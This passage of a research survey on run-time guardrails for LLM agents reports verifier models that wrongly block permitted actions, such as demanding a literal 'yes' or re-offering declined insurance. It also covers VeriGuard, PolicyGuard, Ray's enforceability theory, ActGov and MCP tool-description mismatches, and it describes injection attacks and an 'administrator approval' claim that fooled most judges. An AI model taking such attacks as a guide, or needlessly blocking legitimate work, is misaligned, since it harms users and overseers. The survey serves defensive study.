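which means that if the preconditions C_pre hold when the function p starts, the postconditions C_post hold when it ends. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model, which revises the code or the constraints.

At run time, a model fills in the function's arguments from the agent's inputs and outputs, and the function returns a decision. The proof doesn't cover the model's choice of arguments, so a verified function can still return the wrong decision if an argument is wrong.

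Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, where attackers plant instructions in the user's prompt, in tool results or in the agent's memory, or install a backdoor in its planning. Without a defence, about half of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. None succeeded with VeriGuard, or with a simpler defence in which a model judged each action against the same request without generated code. Task success was higher with VeriGuard than with this simpler defence, at 67.3 per cent compared with 51.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 85.1 compared with 68.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.

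The proof seems to have added little protection on this benchmark. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time. The generated function alone cut the average rate of successful attacks from 53.5 to about 10 per cent, and they report that the rate had reached zero before the verification stage. If the earlier stages already stop every attack, the benchmark can't show how much the proof would help against harder ones.

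VeriGuard's advantage also comes partly from how it intervenes. No task succeeded when it ended the task at the first violation, but 63.3 per cent of tasks succeeded when it stopped the offending tool call and told the agent which policy the call had broken, and still no attack succeeded.

VeriGuard with GPT-4o made no errors on an access-control benchmark for a hospital database. On another for a web agent, it was right in 95.1 per cent of cases. It caught 99 per cent of the forbidden actions there, but about 9 per cent of the actions it blocked were not forbidden.

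As with LeanGuard, VeriGuard's proof removes neither of the two errors. Suppose VeriGuard received the airline's policy and a model wrote the constraint "if the passenger does not want to change or cancel, deny the certificate". Nagini could prove that the function denies the certificate to every such passenger, including the silver member. The proof would also succeed if the model misread the free baggage allowance as three and both the code and the constraint used that number.

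The same limit applies to *interwhen* (2026). In it, a model writes a specification from the policy's rules, then writes a Lean program with a proof that the program is consistent with the specification. Other automatic checks test the formal policy itself for defects. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that translates an agent's instructions into the policy language Cedar and runs Cedar's analyser, which can find rules that conflict or are vacuous. The airline's $50 rule may have neither defect.

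VeriGuard's validation stage could do more to catch a mistake in the document, because it can send questions to a person. Someone at the airline might notice that the rule is wrong when asked whether a delayed passenger who keeps her booking should get nothing. But this only works if a model generates that question and someone who knows the answer replies. In the automatic mode, a model would answer it using the text that contains the mistake.

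Miculicich and colleagues write that generating constraints from ordinary language is error-prone, and that the soundness of the verification depends on the user checking that the constraints match what they intended.

### Guards that interpret the policy for each action

*GuardAgent* (2024) was an early attempt to have a second agent interpret safety requests while the first one works. The second agent uses stored examples to plan how to check the first agent's action, then writes checking code from a set of available functions and runs it. The paper introduced two access-control benchmarks, on which Miculicich and colleagues later tested VeriGuard. One tests rules about which users may access which data in a hospital database, and the other tests rules about which users may perform which web activities. With four different models, GuardAgent reached over 98 per cent accuracy on the hospital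 benchmark and over 83 per cent on the web benchmark.

*AGrail* (2025) gives the model more freedom. According to *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), AGrail generates safety checks for the task at hand and adapts them during use. It stores the results in memory for later tasks. When a guard like this chooses its own checks, there is no fixed text to compare them with for translation errors, and the agent's safety depends on whether the model flags the same risks the owner would. The limitations listed in *AGrail* include its reliance on off-the-shelf models and on reasoning, with external tools used only when necessary.

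PolicyGuard, by Kang and colleagues, draws on both designs. Before deployment, a model sorts the agent's tools into those that change data and those that only read it, and writes a checklist for each tool that changes data. A second pass compares the checklists with the policy document and edits them. Kang and colleagues say this pass catches a missing or invented requirement in roughly 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

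At run time, a verifier model receives the proposed call, the policy document, the tool's checklist and the conversation so far. It marks each checklist item as met or not met, then either passes the call or blocks it and tells the agent in one to three sentences what is missing. Calls that only read data skip the check. The prompt makes the policy document the authority and the checklist a guide, so the verifier can pass a call with an unmet item.

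Kang and colleagues give the verifier the conversation because much of the policy depends on it. They divided the airline's document into 43 requirements and found that 29 depend on the conversation or the result of an earlier lookup. The other 14, such as the limit of five passengers per reservation, concern only the arguments of the call.

They also calculated what a guard loses if it sees only the call. Let A be the call, H the history before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies with the policy given both. If a guard sees only A and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for compliance, its expected squared error is at least

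E[ p(H, A) · (1 − p(H, A)) ] + E[ Var( p(H, A) | A ) ]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the error added by leaving the history out. Suppose an agent makes the same booking call in two situations, half of the time after the customer has confirmed and half of the time without confirmation. A guard that sees the history could be right every time, so the first term is 0. The second term is 1/4, because a guard without the history can do no better than answer 0.5 to every such call.

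Kang and colleagues' main test compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard. Three agents each attempted the 50 airline tasks of τ²-Bench four times, and the verifier was the same model as the agent. GPT 5.4 had generated ToolGuard's code from a human-corrected mapping of rules to tools. The figures are the percentages of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts.

| Agent | No guardrail | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard without checklist | PolicyGuard with checklist |
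|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46 | 52 | 48 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 74 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 50 | 60 |

Across the three agents, PolicyGuard with the checklist raised the number of such tasks by 15. Thirteen of these gains came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse the request, and with the checklist every agent refused correctly in all 24. In the 26 tasks that require a change to the database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained two and the other agents none. The overall gain is statistically significant, but the gain on tasks that require a change is not. In retail and telecom, which were tested only with GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard gained one task out of 114 in each domain.

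ToolGuard's false blocks reduced the number of tasks that the strongest agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reliably completed from 13 to 5, out of the 26 that require a change. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, so it would be more convincing if others got the same result.

Kang and colleagues also removed the conversation from the version of PolicyGuard that has no checklist. None of GPT 5.4's 104 runs on tasks that require a change then succeeded, compared with 26 per cent before. In another test, they removed the policy document and had the verifier block a call whenever any checklist item was unmet. Success on these tasks fell from 44 to 29 per cent, and the share of blocked calls rose from 44 to 60 per cent. The generated checklist therefore seems stricter than the document, although the stricter verdict rule also contributed to these changes.

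An independent check also did better than asking the agent to reconsider. When GPT 5.4 reviewed each change it proposed, using the same document and checklist, it succeeded in all four attempts on 50 per cent of tasks, compared with 58 per cent with PolicyGuard.

Checking increased the average time for an airline task from 32 to 45 seconds with GPT 5.4, and from 68 to 112 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. *NOMOS* reports an average overhead of 74 per cent for its reimplementation of PolicyGuard. Using a smaller verifier, GPT 5.4-mini, removed nearly all of the delay for the GPT 5.4 agent, but the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts fell from 58 to 52 per cent.

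### How faithful a generated checklist is

Kang and colleagues also compared the generated airline checklist with the policy by hand, which directly measures translation errors in this kind of guardrail. Of the policy's 43 requirements, the checklist covered 34 exactly and 8 partially, and it omitted one, which forbids changing cabin after the passenger has flown any part of the trip. Five of the checklist's 48 items included requirements that aren't in the policy, and two of those items had no basis in it at all. The researchers audited their own system and settled disagreements by discussion, so an outside reviewer might count differently.

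Some false blocks came from this extra strictness. In one task, a customer had already declined insurance, but the verifier required the agent to offer it again with its cost and benefits. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed this task in all four attempts without a guardrail and in two with PolicyGuard. In another task, a customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the verifier blocked the change because the answer wasn't literally "yes", though the policy doesn't require that exact reply. Successful attempts at this task fell from four to one.

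Kang and colleagues say that giving the verifier the policy document as well as the checklist limits the effect of errors in the checklist, but doesn't guarantee that the verifier will follow the document where the two conflict. They call PolicyGuard a probabilistic safeguard that improves adherence to the policy but doesn't ensure it. The verifier's prompt describes the document as the "authoritative source of truth", so any mistake in the document becomes part of the standard the verifier is told to apply.

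The $50 rule is one of the 43 requirements, and Kang and colleagues paraphrase it as a certificate of $50 per passenger for a delayed flight "after change/cancel". A verifier that follows this reading should block the silver member's certificate, because the conversation shows that she refused to rebook. If ToolGuard indeed has no access to the conversation, it might miss the refusal and allow the certificate. When a rule is mistaken, a check with more information can therefore lead to a worse outcome for the airline.

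### Rules that a compliance team writes in plain language

Google is previewing a run-time check of this kind on its Gemini platform, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call*. A company's legal or compliance team writes rules in plain language, and a language model compares each proposed tool call with those rules and with what the user asked for. If the call fails either comparison, the system replaces the agent's response with a denial and records the reason.

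In Google's example, a finance team's agent can search files, send email and delete drafts. One rule allows unreleased quarterly results to be sent only to company addresses, however urgent the request or senior the person asking. The judge lets the agent email the results to the company's controller but blocks an email to an outside investor. When a document contains a hidden instruction to delete drafts, the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

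This design has no separate translation step that could introduce an error, but the model still has to interpret the rule each time. Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, wrote that verdicts may vary and recommended that companies review them in a trial mode before enforcing them. She also recommended adding facts that a rule depends on, such as the date of the earnings release, to the agent's instructions. Help Net Security gives no figures on how often the judge is right.

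A judge that correctly applies Google's example rule could still block an email that the company needs to send. If the company's outside auditors needed the results before publication and used their own email addresses, the rule would require the judge to block the email. Sehrawat wrote that the feature complements a company's legal and compliance reviews and does not replace them, so reviewers are still responsible for finding such mistakes in the rules.

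### How often models translate correctly

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on making the plans of language-model agents safe. They divide the field into specification, which turns a human requirement into a formal property; verification, which determines whether a plan has that property; and enforcement, which acts when it doesn't. They count 8 studies on specification, 15 on verification and 10 on enforcement, with one study counted in two groups. The other 6 are surveys or describe basic techniques.

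They conclude that specification is the bottleneck. Their main evidence is that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of models' translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language were semantically correct. This language describes a task's starting situation, goal and possible actions so that a planning program can search for a solution. The planner can accept a well-formed translation even if it describes a different task from the one in the text. Similarly, code can pass its proof against a misread policy.

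The percentages are a weak guide to guardrails. For semantic errors in specifications, Dantas and colleagues cite a 2025 survey on language models that translate planning tasks, so the measurements may well come from an even older study of older models. The benchmark also concerns planning tasks, not company policies. Kang and colleagues found 34 of 43 requirements (79 per cent) exact, but they counted individual requirements in one document that a model had already reviewed, so the two results can't be compared directly.

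Dantas and colleagues graded their own evidence for nine main claims using GRADE, a method from medicine for judging how far a body of evidence can be trusted. Seven claims received the lowest rating, "very low". Each of the seven claims rests on one or two studies in narrow domains, and further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

The review's search was also incomplete. One reviewer screened the studies in May 2026. In September, three of the researchers screened the results of a repeated search and agreed on ten earlier studies that the first search had missed, including *GuardAgent*, *AGrail* and *ShieldAgent*. They reported the omission but did not add the ten to the original 38 studies, because they were keeping to the protocol they had fixed in advance. The review's conclusions therefore do not cover three of the best-known guardrails that work from a written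 policy or safety request.

Dantas and colleagues describe a bottleneck between the human requirement and its formal version. The semantic score measures whether a translation keeps the meaning of its source, but does not check whether the source itself is right.

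## What a monitor can guarantee

Even a perfectly translated policy may be impossible for a program to enforce by watching an agent act. Computer scientists had already worked out the limits of this kind of enforcement for ordinary programs. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that observe each step of a running program and stop it if its next step would break the policy. Such a monitor can base its decision on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

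### Violations that show in a finite stretch of behaviour

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a run that breaks it does so after a finite number of steps, whatever follows. If Γ is the set of acceptable runs, then for every run σ

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ : σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ and τ is any continuation.

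One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file, and it stops the program at the first attempt to send a message afterwards. But no monitor of this kind can guarantee that a seller serves every customer who has paid. A seller who has not yet served a customer could still serve them later, so the violation is never final. The monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else after taking a payment, but the seller can then do nothing and never serve the customer.

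The functions ψ used earlier to represent policies always define safety properties, because a run violates such a policy at the first call that ψ denies. They also can't require the agent to act.

Some safety properties are also unenforceable. A monitor can't guarantee that no user waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because it can't stop time. If the limit is ten program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit.

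A monitor also cannot always determine whether an output leaks a secret, because the answer can depend on what the program would have produced if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule. FORGE's email rule seems to be stricter in this way, since it can block an email that draws on a confidential file but reveals nothing from it.

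Making a rule stricter never violates a safety property, but it may forbid runs that the original policy permits. A monitor that blocks every action, for example, satisfies every safety property. A useful guarantee must therefore also specify which runs the monitor must allow.

### Holding actions back

*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies more powerful monitors, which can suppress actions that a program attempts and insert actions on the program's behalf. These monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

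An edit automaton can enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. It holds each payment back until the program issues the confirmation, then releases both. If the confirmation never comes, the automaton never releases the payment, so nobody outside the system sees an unconfirmed payment.

Holding a payment until the agent confirms it works only if the payment can wait. An agent that calls a payment tool may need the result, such as a transaction number, before it can continue. If the monitor holds the payment back, the agent may never reach the point of confirming it.

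### A gate before irreversible actions

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, preprint, July 2026) adapts this theory to agents whose actions cannot be undone. Its guardrail, which Ray calls a gate, has access to the history of executed actions and the next proposed action.

Ray requires a gate to be sound and transparent. A gate is sound if the executed actions never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters anything in a run that complies with the policy. A gate that blocks everything is sound but not transparent.

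The main theorem is that a gate can meet both requirements if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognize every finite history that the policy still permits. The theorem assumes the policy permits at least one run. It covers gates with a finite number of internal states, a fixed number of stored values, and counters, including a separate counter for each recipient or other key. A gate may also consult outside facts, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list, but the theorem assumes the answers are always right.

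A gate can enforce such a policy by tracking the history and blocking exactly those actions that would make the history impermissible. Conversely, if a policy isn't a safety property, there is a forbidden run in which every finite beginning could still develop into a permitted run. A transparent gate must therefore allow each step, and so it allows the whole forbidden run.

A daily transfer cap is enforceable. Let s(k, w) be the amount already sent to recipient k on day w, starting at zero, and let c be the cap. When the agent proposes to send v, the gate applies this rule:

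- If s(k, w) + v > c, block the transfer.
- Otherwise, allow it and add v to s(k, w).

With a daily cap of $500 per recipient, an agent can send a supplier $300 and then $150, which brings the counter to $450. The gate then blocks a further $100, because the total would be $550, but allows $50. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because the agent could otherwise evade the cap by entering tomorrow's date.

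No gate can enforce the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed. The gate has to allow a proposed payment, because the agent may later confirm it and so comply. If the agent never confirms it, the money has already been sent. Replacing the payment with a different action would also interfere with a compliant run.

A developer can often enforce a related safety property instead, for example that the agent may not close a conversation while a payment is unconfirmed. Agent-C's check for open files at the end of a run is similar. But a gate cannot prevent a customer from hanging up or an agent from crashing.

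The airline's duty to the silver member has the same form as the confirmation rule. Even if the airline corrected its policy, a gate could only stop the agent from closing the case without offering her $150, not make the agent offer it.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) reach a similar result for monitors that stop a program in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. A monitor can block every forbidden sequence of actions and allow every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences are forbidden. If the policy is a list of harmful actions, the monitor only has to check whether the next action is on the list. But no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether the program would ever perform one of those actions, given only its code. This favours checking an agent's tool calls over predicting its behaviour from the code it writes.

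The advantage disappears if the harm is in the content that an action delivers. Writing a file is an ordinary action, but determining whether the file contains a harmful program is the original problem again.

Ray also examines whether a tool can check a policy before deployment. If the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero, no algorithm can determine for every policy even whether it forbids anything. Such an algorithm does exist for a more restricted language in which, among other limits, counters only rise and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. That language can still express spending caps, rate limits and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

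### Misses and false blocks

A program can add up transfers exactly, but it can't reliably tell whether an email contains personal information. To enforce rules that require this kind of judgment, a gate usually uses a model to score each call for risk and blocks calls whose score reaches a threshold. The miss rate β is the share of violations that the gate allows, and the false-block rate α is the share of compliant calls that it blocks.

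Let I be the information available to the gate. Ray defines roc_I(β) as the lowest false-block rate that any rule using only I can achieve with a miss rate of at most β. As β falls, roc_I(β) stays the same or rises, so a gate already at this limit may have to accept more false blocks to reduce its misses. A badly designed gate may be able to reduce both kinds of error by using I better. But no different threshold, combination of scores or extra processing of I can bring the false-block rate below roc_I(β) while keeping the miss rate at or below β. The result applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, and Ray does not claim it as new.

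Ray checks the theory with an artificial judge, which shows how steep the frontier can be. The judge's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for permitted calls and 2.5 for violations. These distributions imply the following error rates.

| Miss rate | Lowest possible false-block rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

Small miss rates also add up over a long run. If each of H calls is independently a violation with probability q, the chance that the gate allows at least one is

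1 − (1 − qβ)^H

If an agent makes 20 calls and on average one in ten is a violation, a monitor that misses 5 per cent of violations has about a 10 per cent chance of missing at least one.

More information can lower the frontier if the judge can use it. Ray tested this with tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. Each of 123 pairs contained the same tool call twice, once requested by the user and once by untrusted tool output. A judge given only the call could do no better than chance at telling the two apart. Given the context as well, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized call a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and gave both calls the same score in the other 108.

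An operator can choose the threshold with conformal calibration, a statistical method that needs a set of labelled violations. It limits the average risk of an unsafe run to a target δ, as long as the violations in use are statistically like the labelled ones. With n labelled violations and H calls per run, the threshold is the k-th lowest of their scores, where

k = ⌊(n + 1)δ / H⌋

If k is 0, the gate blocks everything. To avoid this with a target of 5 per cent, the gate needs at least 19 labelled violations if a run has one call and 399 if it has 20. Ray gives another version that avoids the factor H by calibrating on whole runs, but those runs must be comparable.

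Ray tried the method with 23 judges on 132 AgentDojo instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. At a target of 5 per cent, every judge's gate blocked everything because the calibration half of the data held too few violations. At 10 per cent, a gate using Gemma 2 9B missed 1 per cent of the attackers' goals but blocked 78 per cent of the legitimate instructions. These results show that a gate can meet its statistical guarantee and still be useless, but they are poor evidence of how the judges would perform on real tool calls, because the judges saw the instructions without context.

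The guarantee also fails if an attacker changes the judge's input. Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the 35 attackers' goals and kept the threshold fixed. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges, including Gemma 2 9B, where it rose from 23 to 80 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5 it fell from 29 to 14 per cent, which could be due to chance. Such claims would not affect the transfer cap, because its counter does not depend on them.

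### When blocking changes the next proposal

The frontier describes a single decision. But an agent often reacts to a block by trying something else, so a gate can change the calls it later checks. Ray proves that tests without blocking may not show how well a gate will work once it blocks.

The proof compares two agents that make at most two calls. The first call is a violation with probability q. If the gate allows it, the second call is always harmless, so the two agents behave identically in any test without blocking. After a block, agent A's second call is still harmless, but agent B's is a violation with probability p. To keep the example simple, the judge gives every call the same score. A gate that tolerates no violations must therefore block every first call, and with agent B it must block the second call too. The expected number of permitted calls that it blocks is

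- 1 − q for agent A
- (1 − q) + (1 − p) for agent B

If q is 0.1 and p is 0.2, these come to 0.9 and 1.7. An operator could not work out which figure to expect by analyzing the unblocked runs, because the data are the same for both agents.

A gate can block fewer permitted calls, for the same limit on unsafe runs, if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In another constructed example, a second call always receives the same low score, but the probability that it is a violation is 60 per cent if the gate blocked a high-scoring call before it and 2 per cent if the blocked call had a low score. When at most 5 per cent of runs may be unsafe, the best gate with a record blocks an average of 0.55 permitted calls per run, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and the step number.

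Ray also ran an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B through 949 AgentDojo episodes, with and without a gate. Attacks succeeded in 45 episodes without a gate and in 4 with a strict gate. The strict gate also blocked 78 per cent of all proposed calls and reduced task success. In the workspace tasks, it blocked 85 per cent of calls, although no attack succeeded there without a gate. A lighter gate with a different judge blocked 12 per cent of calls overall, and 30 attacks succeeded. The reduction from 45 to 30 is not statistically significant across the task groups.

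Ray repeated 389 episodes and compared the outcomes pair by pair. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent and 5 only when it was present. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking sent the agent down a different path, but some of them may be ordinary variation between runs. Without any gate, these same episodes had 45 successful attacks the first time and 38 the second. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on this experiment, but the size of the effect in real agents remains uncertain.

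### The error that remains under perfect enforcement

These guarantees concern the policy the monitor receives. Schneider warned in 2000 that someone must still establish that a formal rule matches the informal requirement. For example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" includes every way to send a message, and some of those ways may be deep inside the system. Amer and colleagues likewise distinguish complying with a policy from being safe, and add that blocking permitted actions or information can cause harm.

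The remaining error can be estimated with a calculation, which is this report's own and uses illustrative numbers, not measurements. Let d(σ, a) be the gate's decision on call a in state σ. If the gate enforces the written policy π_spec perfectly, then d = π_spec everywhere, so the gate disagrees with the requirement π_req only in the policy gap, the set of cases where π_spec and π_req differ, and it disagrees in all of them.

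Now suppose that a share g of the proposed actions falls in the gap. Suppose also that the gate departs from the written policy in a share e of cases, equally often inside and outside the gap. Outside the gap, the gate is wrong when it departs from the written policy. Inside, it is wrong when it follows the policy, and because there are only two possible decisions, a departure there happens to give the owner the right result. The share of wrong decisions is

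W = g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e

If the written policy is wrong for 3 per cent of actions (g) and the gate misapplies it 1 per cent of the time (e), the gate will make 394 wrong decisions in 10,000 actions. In 297 of the 300 cases in the gap, it follows the policy and is therefore wrong. It also misapplies the policy in 97 of the other 9,700 cases. A perfect gate would still make 300 wrong decisions. If the owner instead narrowed the gap to 1 per cent and kept the imperfect gate, there would be 198.

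The assumption that errors are equally common inside and outside the gap may well be false. A model that judges calls might depart from the written rule more often in cases like the silver member's, because she appears to deserve the money. If it erred in 1 per cent of cases outside the gap but departed from the policy in more than about 32 per cent of cases inside it, it would make fewer wrong decisions than the perfect gate. But a model that sets a rule aside for a deserving passenger may also do so for a convincing liar. The formula also gives every wrong decision the same weight, whether the gate withholds a $150 certificate or lets an agent wipe a database.

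An operator can estimate e by comparing the gate's decisions with the written policy. Estimating g requires someone who knows what the owner wants where that differs from the policy. Even then, the formula leaves out the silver member if the agent never offers her a certificate.

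## Whether the facts a check relies on are true

The calculation above assumed that the gate's record of the state σ is true, but records can be false. Suppose that the airline has corrected its compensation rule, so that a silver member with a delayed flight gets her money whether or not she rebooks, and that a program enforces the new rule without error. If someone entered the wrong arrival time and the flight record shows a punctual plane, the program will still refuse her the $150. Let σ̂ be the state on record. Even when the policy gap is empty, the gate decides wrongly on a call a whenever

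π_req(σ̂, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a)

Many false entries do no harm by this measure. A misspelt street name, for example, doesn't change what the airline owes her.

Tests on τ-bench can't show how often false records lead to wrong decisions. The benchmark's airline is simulated, so a flight is late if and only if the database lists it as late.

### Who supplies the inputs

| Input | Who supplies it | What a guardrail can verify |
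|---|---|---|
| Database records | The organization's staff and software, including the agent's own earlier calls | It can read the record directly, but needs a second source to find out whether the record is true. |
| The conversation | The customer and the agent | It can confirm that someone wrote the words, not that they are true. |
| Arguments of the call | The agent | It can check whatever the database also holds, such as who owns an order. |
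| Descriptions of tools | The tool's developer | It learns nothing from the description alone. Someone has to run the tool or read its code. |
| Statements about the environment | The operator, usually in the prompt | Someone has to test them, for instance by trying to open a connection. |

Agents can write errors into database records, which otherwise seem the safest source of facts because the guardrail can query them itself instead of relying on the agent's report. If an agent wrongly records that a passenger bought insurance, a later check will find her eligible for compensation. LeanGuard blocks a call when a record it needs is missing, but this doesn't catch a record that is wrong.

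Whether a guardrail can check a rule from the conversation alone largely depends on the rule. If the rule requires the customer's consent, the guardrail can read the transcript to see whether she gave it. But if the rule allows a refund for illness, the transcript contains only her claim that she was ill. The airline can ask for a doctor's letter or accept that some customers will lie.

A guardrail can catch an argument that the agent invented, such as a nonexistent reservation number, by looking it up. It can also recalculate the number of paid bags from the passenger's status and cabin. It can't look up an argument that records the agent's judgement, such as the reason for a refund.

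Operators sometimes supply facts themselves. Google advises putting the date of an earnings release in the agent's instructions, where the judge can use it. If the company postpones the release and nobody updates the instructions, the judge will apply the right rule using the old date.

### ActGov's record of each call

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, tried to limit how much of a check depends on interpreting text. Their guardrail turns each proposed call and its context into a set of fields, each with a short list of possible values. A program then applies the rules only to these fields.

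Software computes most of the basic fields from structured data. They include whether the user's task permits the tool, whether the call sends anything outward and whether the agent has already read something sensitive. Six other fields concern meaning, and a language model fills four of them by choosing from the permitted values:

- the role of an argument, such as payee or calendar participant
- the origin of an argument, such as the user's request or injected content
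- whether the user's task requires a look at an account balance
- whether the content of a calendar entry belongs to the task

ActGov uses logic to derive further fields from the basic ones, and five of these derived fields depend on the model's answers. Eight of the 19 rules in the published catalogue list at least one field that the model helped to fill.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and an attacker has put a different account number in an email the agent reads. The agent proposes to pay the attacker. The program can verify that the call is a payment and that the task permits payments, but the model has to determine where the account number came from. A rule denies the call if the model chooses "untrusted injected content", but not if it chooses "explicit user target".

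Before deployment, a solver tests the rules against a list of safety assertions. For each assertion A, it searches for a record r and a verdict v such that

∃r, v : Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

where Domain(r) means that r is a possible record and P(r, v) that the rules give it the verdict v. If the search finds nothing, the rules satisfy the assertion for every possible record. The proof doesn't cover the step from the conversation to the record. If the model picks the wrong value, the solver has verified the rules for a situation that the agent isn't in. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this step "necessarily relies on the LLM's natural language understanding", and argue that a narrow question with a fixed set of answers leaves less room for error than a request for a verdict.

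Tests of ActGov used four models and attacks planted in tool results. On AgentDojo, 3 to 7 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with ActGov. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks, ActGov reduced the rate from 4–11 per cent to below 1 per cent. Success on tasks without an attack fell in seven of the eight comparisons, most sharply for DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDyn, from 76.7 to 60.0 per cent. When DeepSeek-v4-pro attempted the AgentDyn tasks under rules developed on AgentDojo, it completed only 10 per cent.

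Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the model fills a field wrongly, so readers can't distinguish extraction errors from the effects of rules that are too strict. The attacks are also meant to steer the agent, but an attacker who knew about ActGov might write text to make the model misjudge where an argument came from, much as Ray's short claims of administrator approval misled most of the judges.

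ActGov takes the user's request and the tool specifications as given. For example, one of its computed fields records a change of state if the tool's specification marks one. If the specification is wrong about this, the field is wrong too, even though the computation is exact.

### What a tool's developer declares

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a server offers tools to a client, the program that runs the agent. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments. It may also have annotations, which are hints for the client, such as that the tool only reads data or that its changes may be destructive.

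Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained in a March blog post that a server can label a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The project says that a policy engine may use annotations as one input among several, but that guarantees should come from network controls and sandboxes.

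By default, the specification treats a tool with no annotations as one that changes things, perhaps destructively, and reaches outside systems. According to the same post, clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults, and most trust a server simply because the user installed it.

Even a trusted developer's server can have inaccurate tool descriptions, because an honest developer may change the code and forget to update the text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often the two disagree. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. For each tool, software collected the code, including helper functions up to three calls deep, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared it with the description. They asked the model once whether the two were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent, and used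 a third prompt to decide if the answers contradicted each other.

Of the 17,030 tools with a usable description, 1,907 (11.2 per cent) had one that didn't match the code, and 35 per cent of the servers had at least one such tool. The most common fault was describing functions that the code lacks, which may waste an agent's time but isn't much of a threat to a guardrail. Other mismatches are more serious. One tool was described as giving weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. In about a quarter of the mismatches, or just under 3 per cent of the tools with usable descriptions, the main fault was an undisclosed side effect, such as changing stored data or sending data to an outside server.

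To test the method, two of the researchers examined 200 tools that it had flagged and 200 that it had passed. They found eight wrong flags and five missed mismatches. The method passed far more tools than it flagged, so each miss in the sample represents more tools than each wrong flag does. If these error rates held for all the tools, about 13 per cent of the descriptions would be wrong, although an estimate based on five misses is rough.

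Shi and colleagues didn't weight servers by popularity, so their figures describe the servers available rather than the ones agents use. A small group of 183 servers accounted for 60 per cent of the mismatches. They also read the code without running it, and compared it with the descriptions but not with the read-only and destructive hints. Across 10,831 servers, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found 3,449 parameters whose descriptions didn't fit the schema or the code. That count doesn't show what share of tools is affected, but it confirms that the problem isn't confined to a few careless developers.

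A wrong tool description can remove a check. PolicyGuard doesn't check calls to tools that a model has classed as read-only, so if the model based that classification on a description that omitted a side effect, the calls that caused the side effect would never reach the verifier.

### Testing the tool instead of trusting the description

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) investigates whether a tool's description is accurate. The system reads the description, records the tool's requests to the operating system, runs the tool in a controlled environment with imitations of outside services, and analyses the source code if it is available. It then converts this evidence into facts, such as "this tool can run shell commands" or "this tool contacted a server that its description doesn't mention".

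A logic program applies rules to these facts, first to decide whether to admit the tool at all and later to decide whether a particular call suits the current task. One rule, given as an illustration, reads in plain notation:

deny(T) ⇐ capability(T, shell_exec) ∧ network_access(T)

The second decision also considers earlier calls. A tool that queries a database and a tool that updates a project on GitHub may each be acceptable on its own, but ToolGuardian blocks the update if it would send database records outside.

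Ravindran and Deochake tested admission on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. The malicious tools were altered versions of real open-source tools that kept the original descriptions. The table shows how many of each the logic program rejected as the evidence accumulated.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 |
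| Plus operating-system requests | 5 | 0 |
| Plus effects observed in trial runs | 6 | 0 |
| Plus source code | 7 | 2 |

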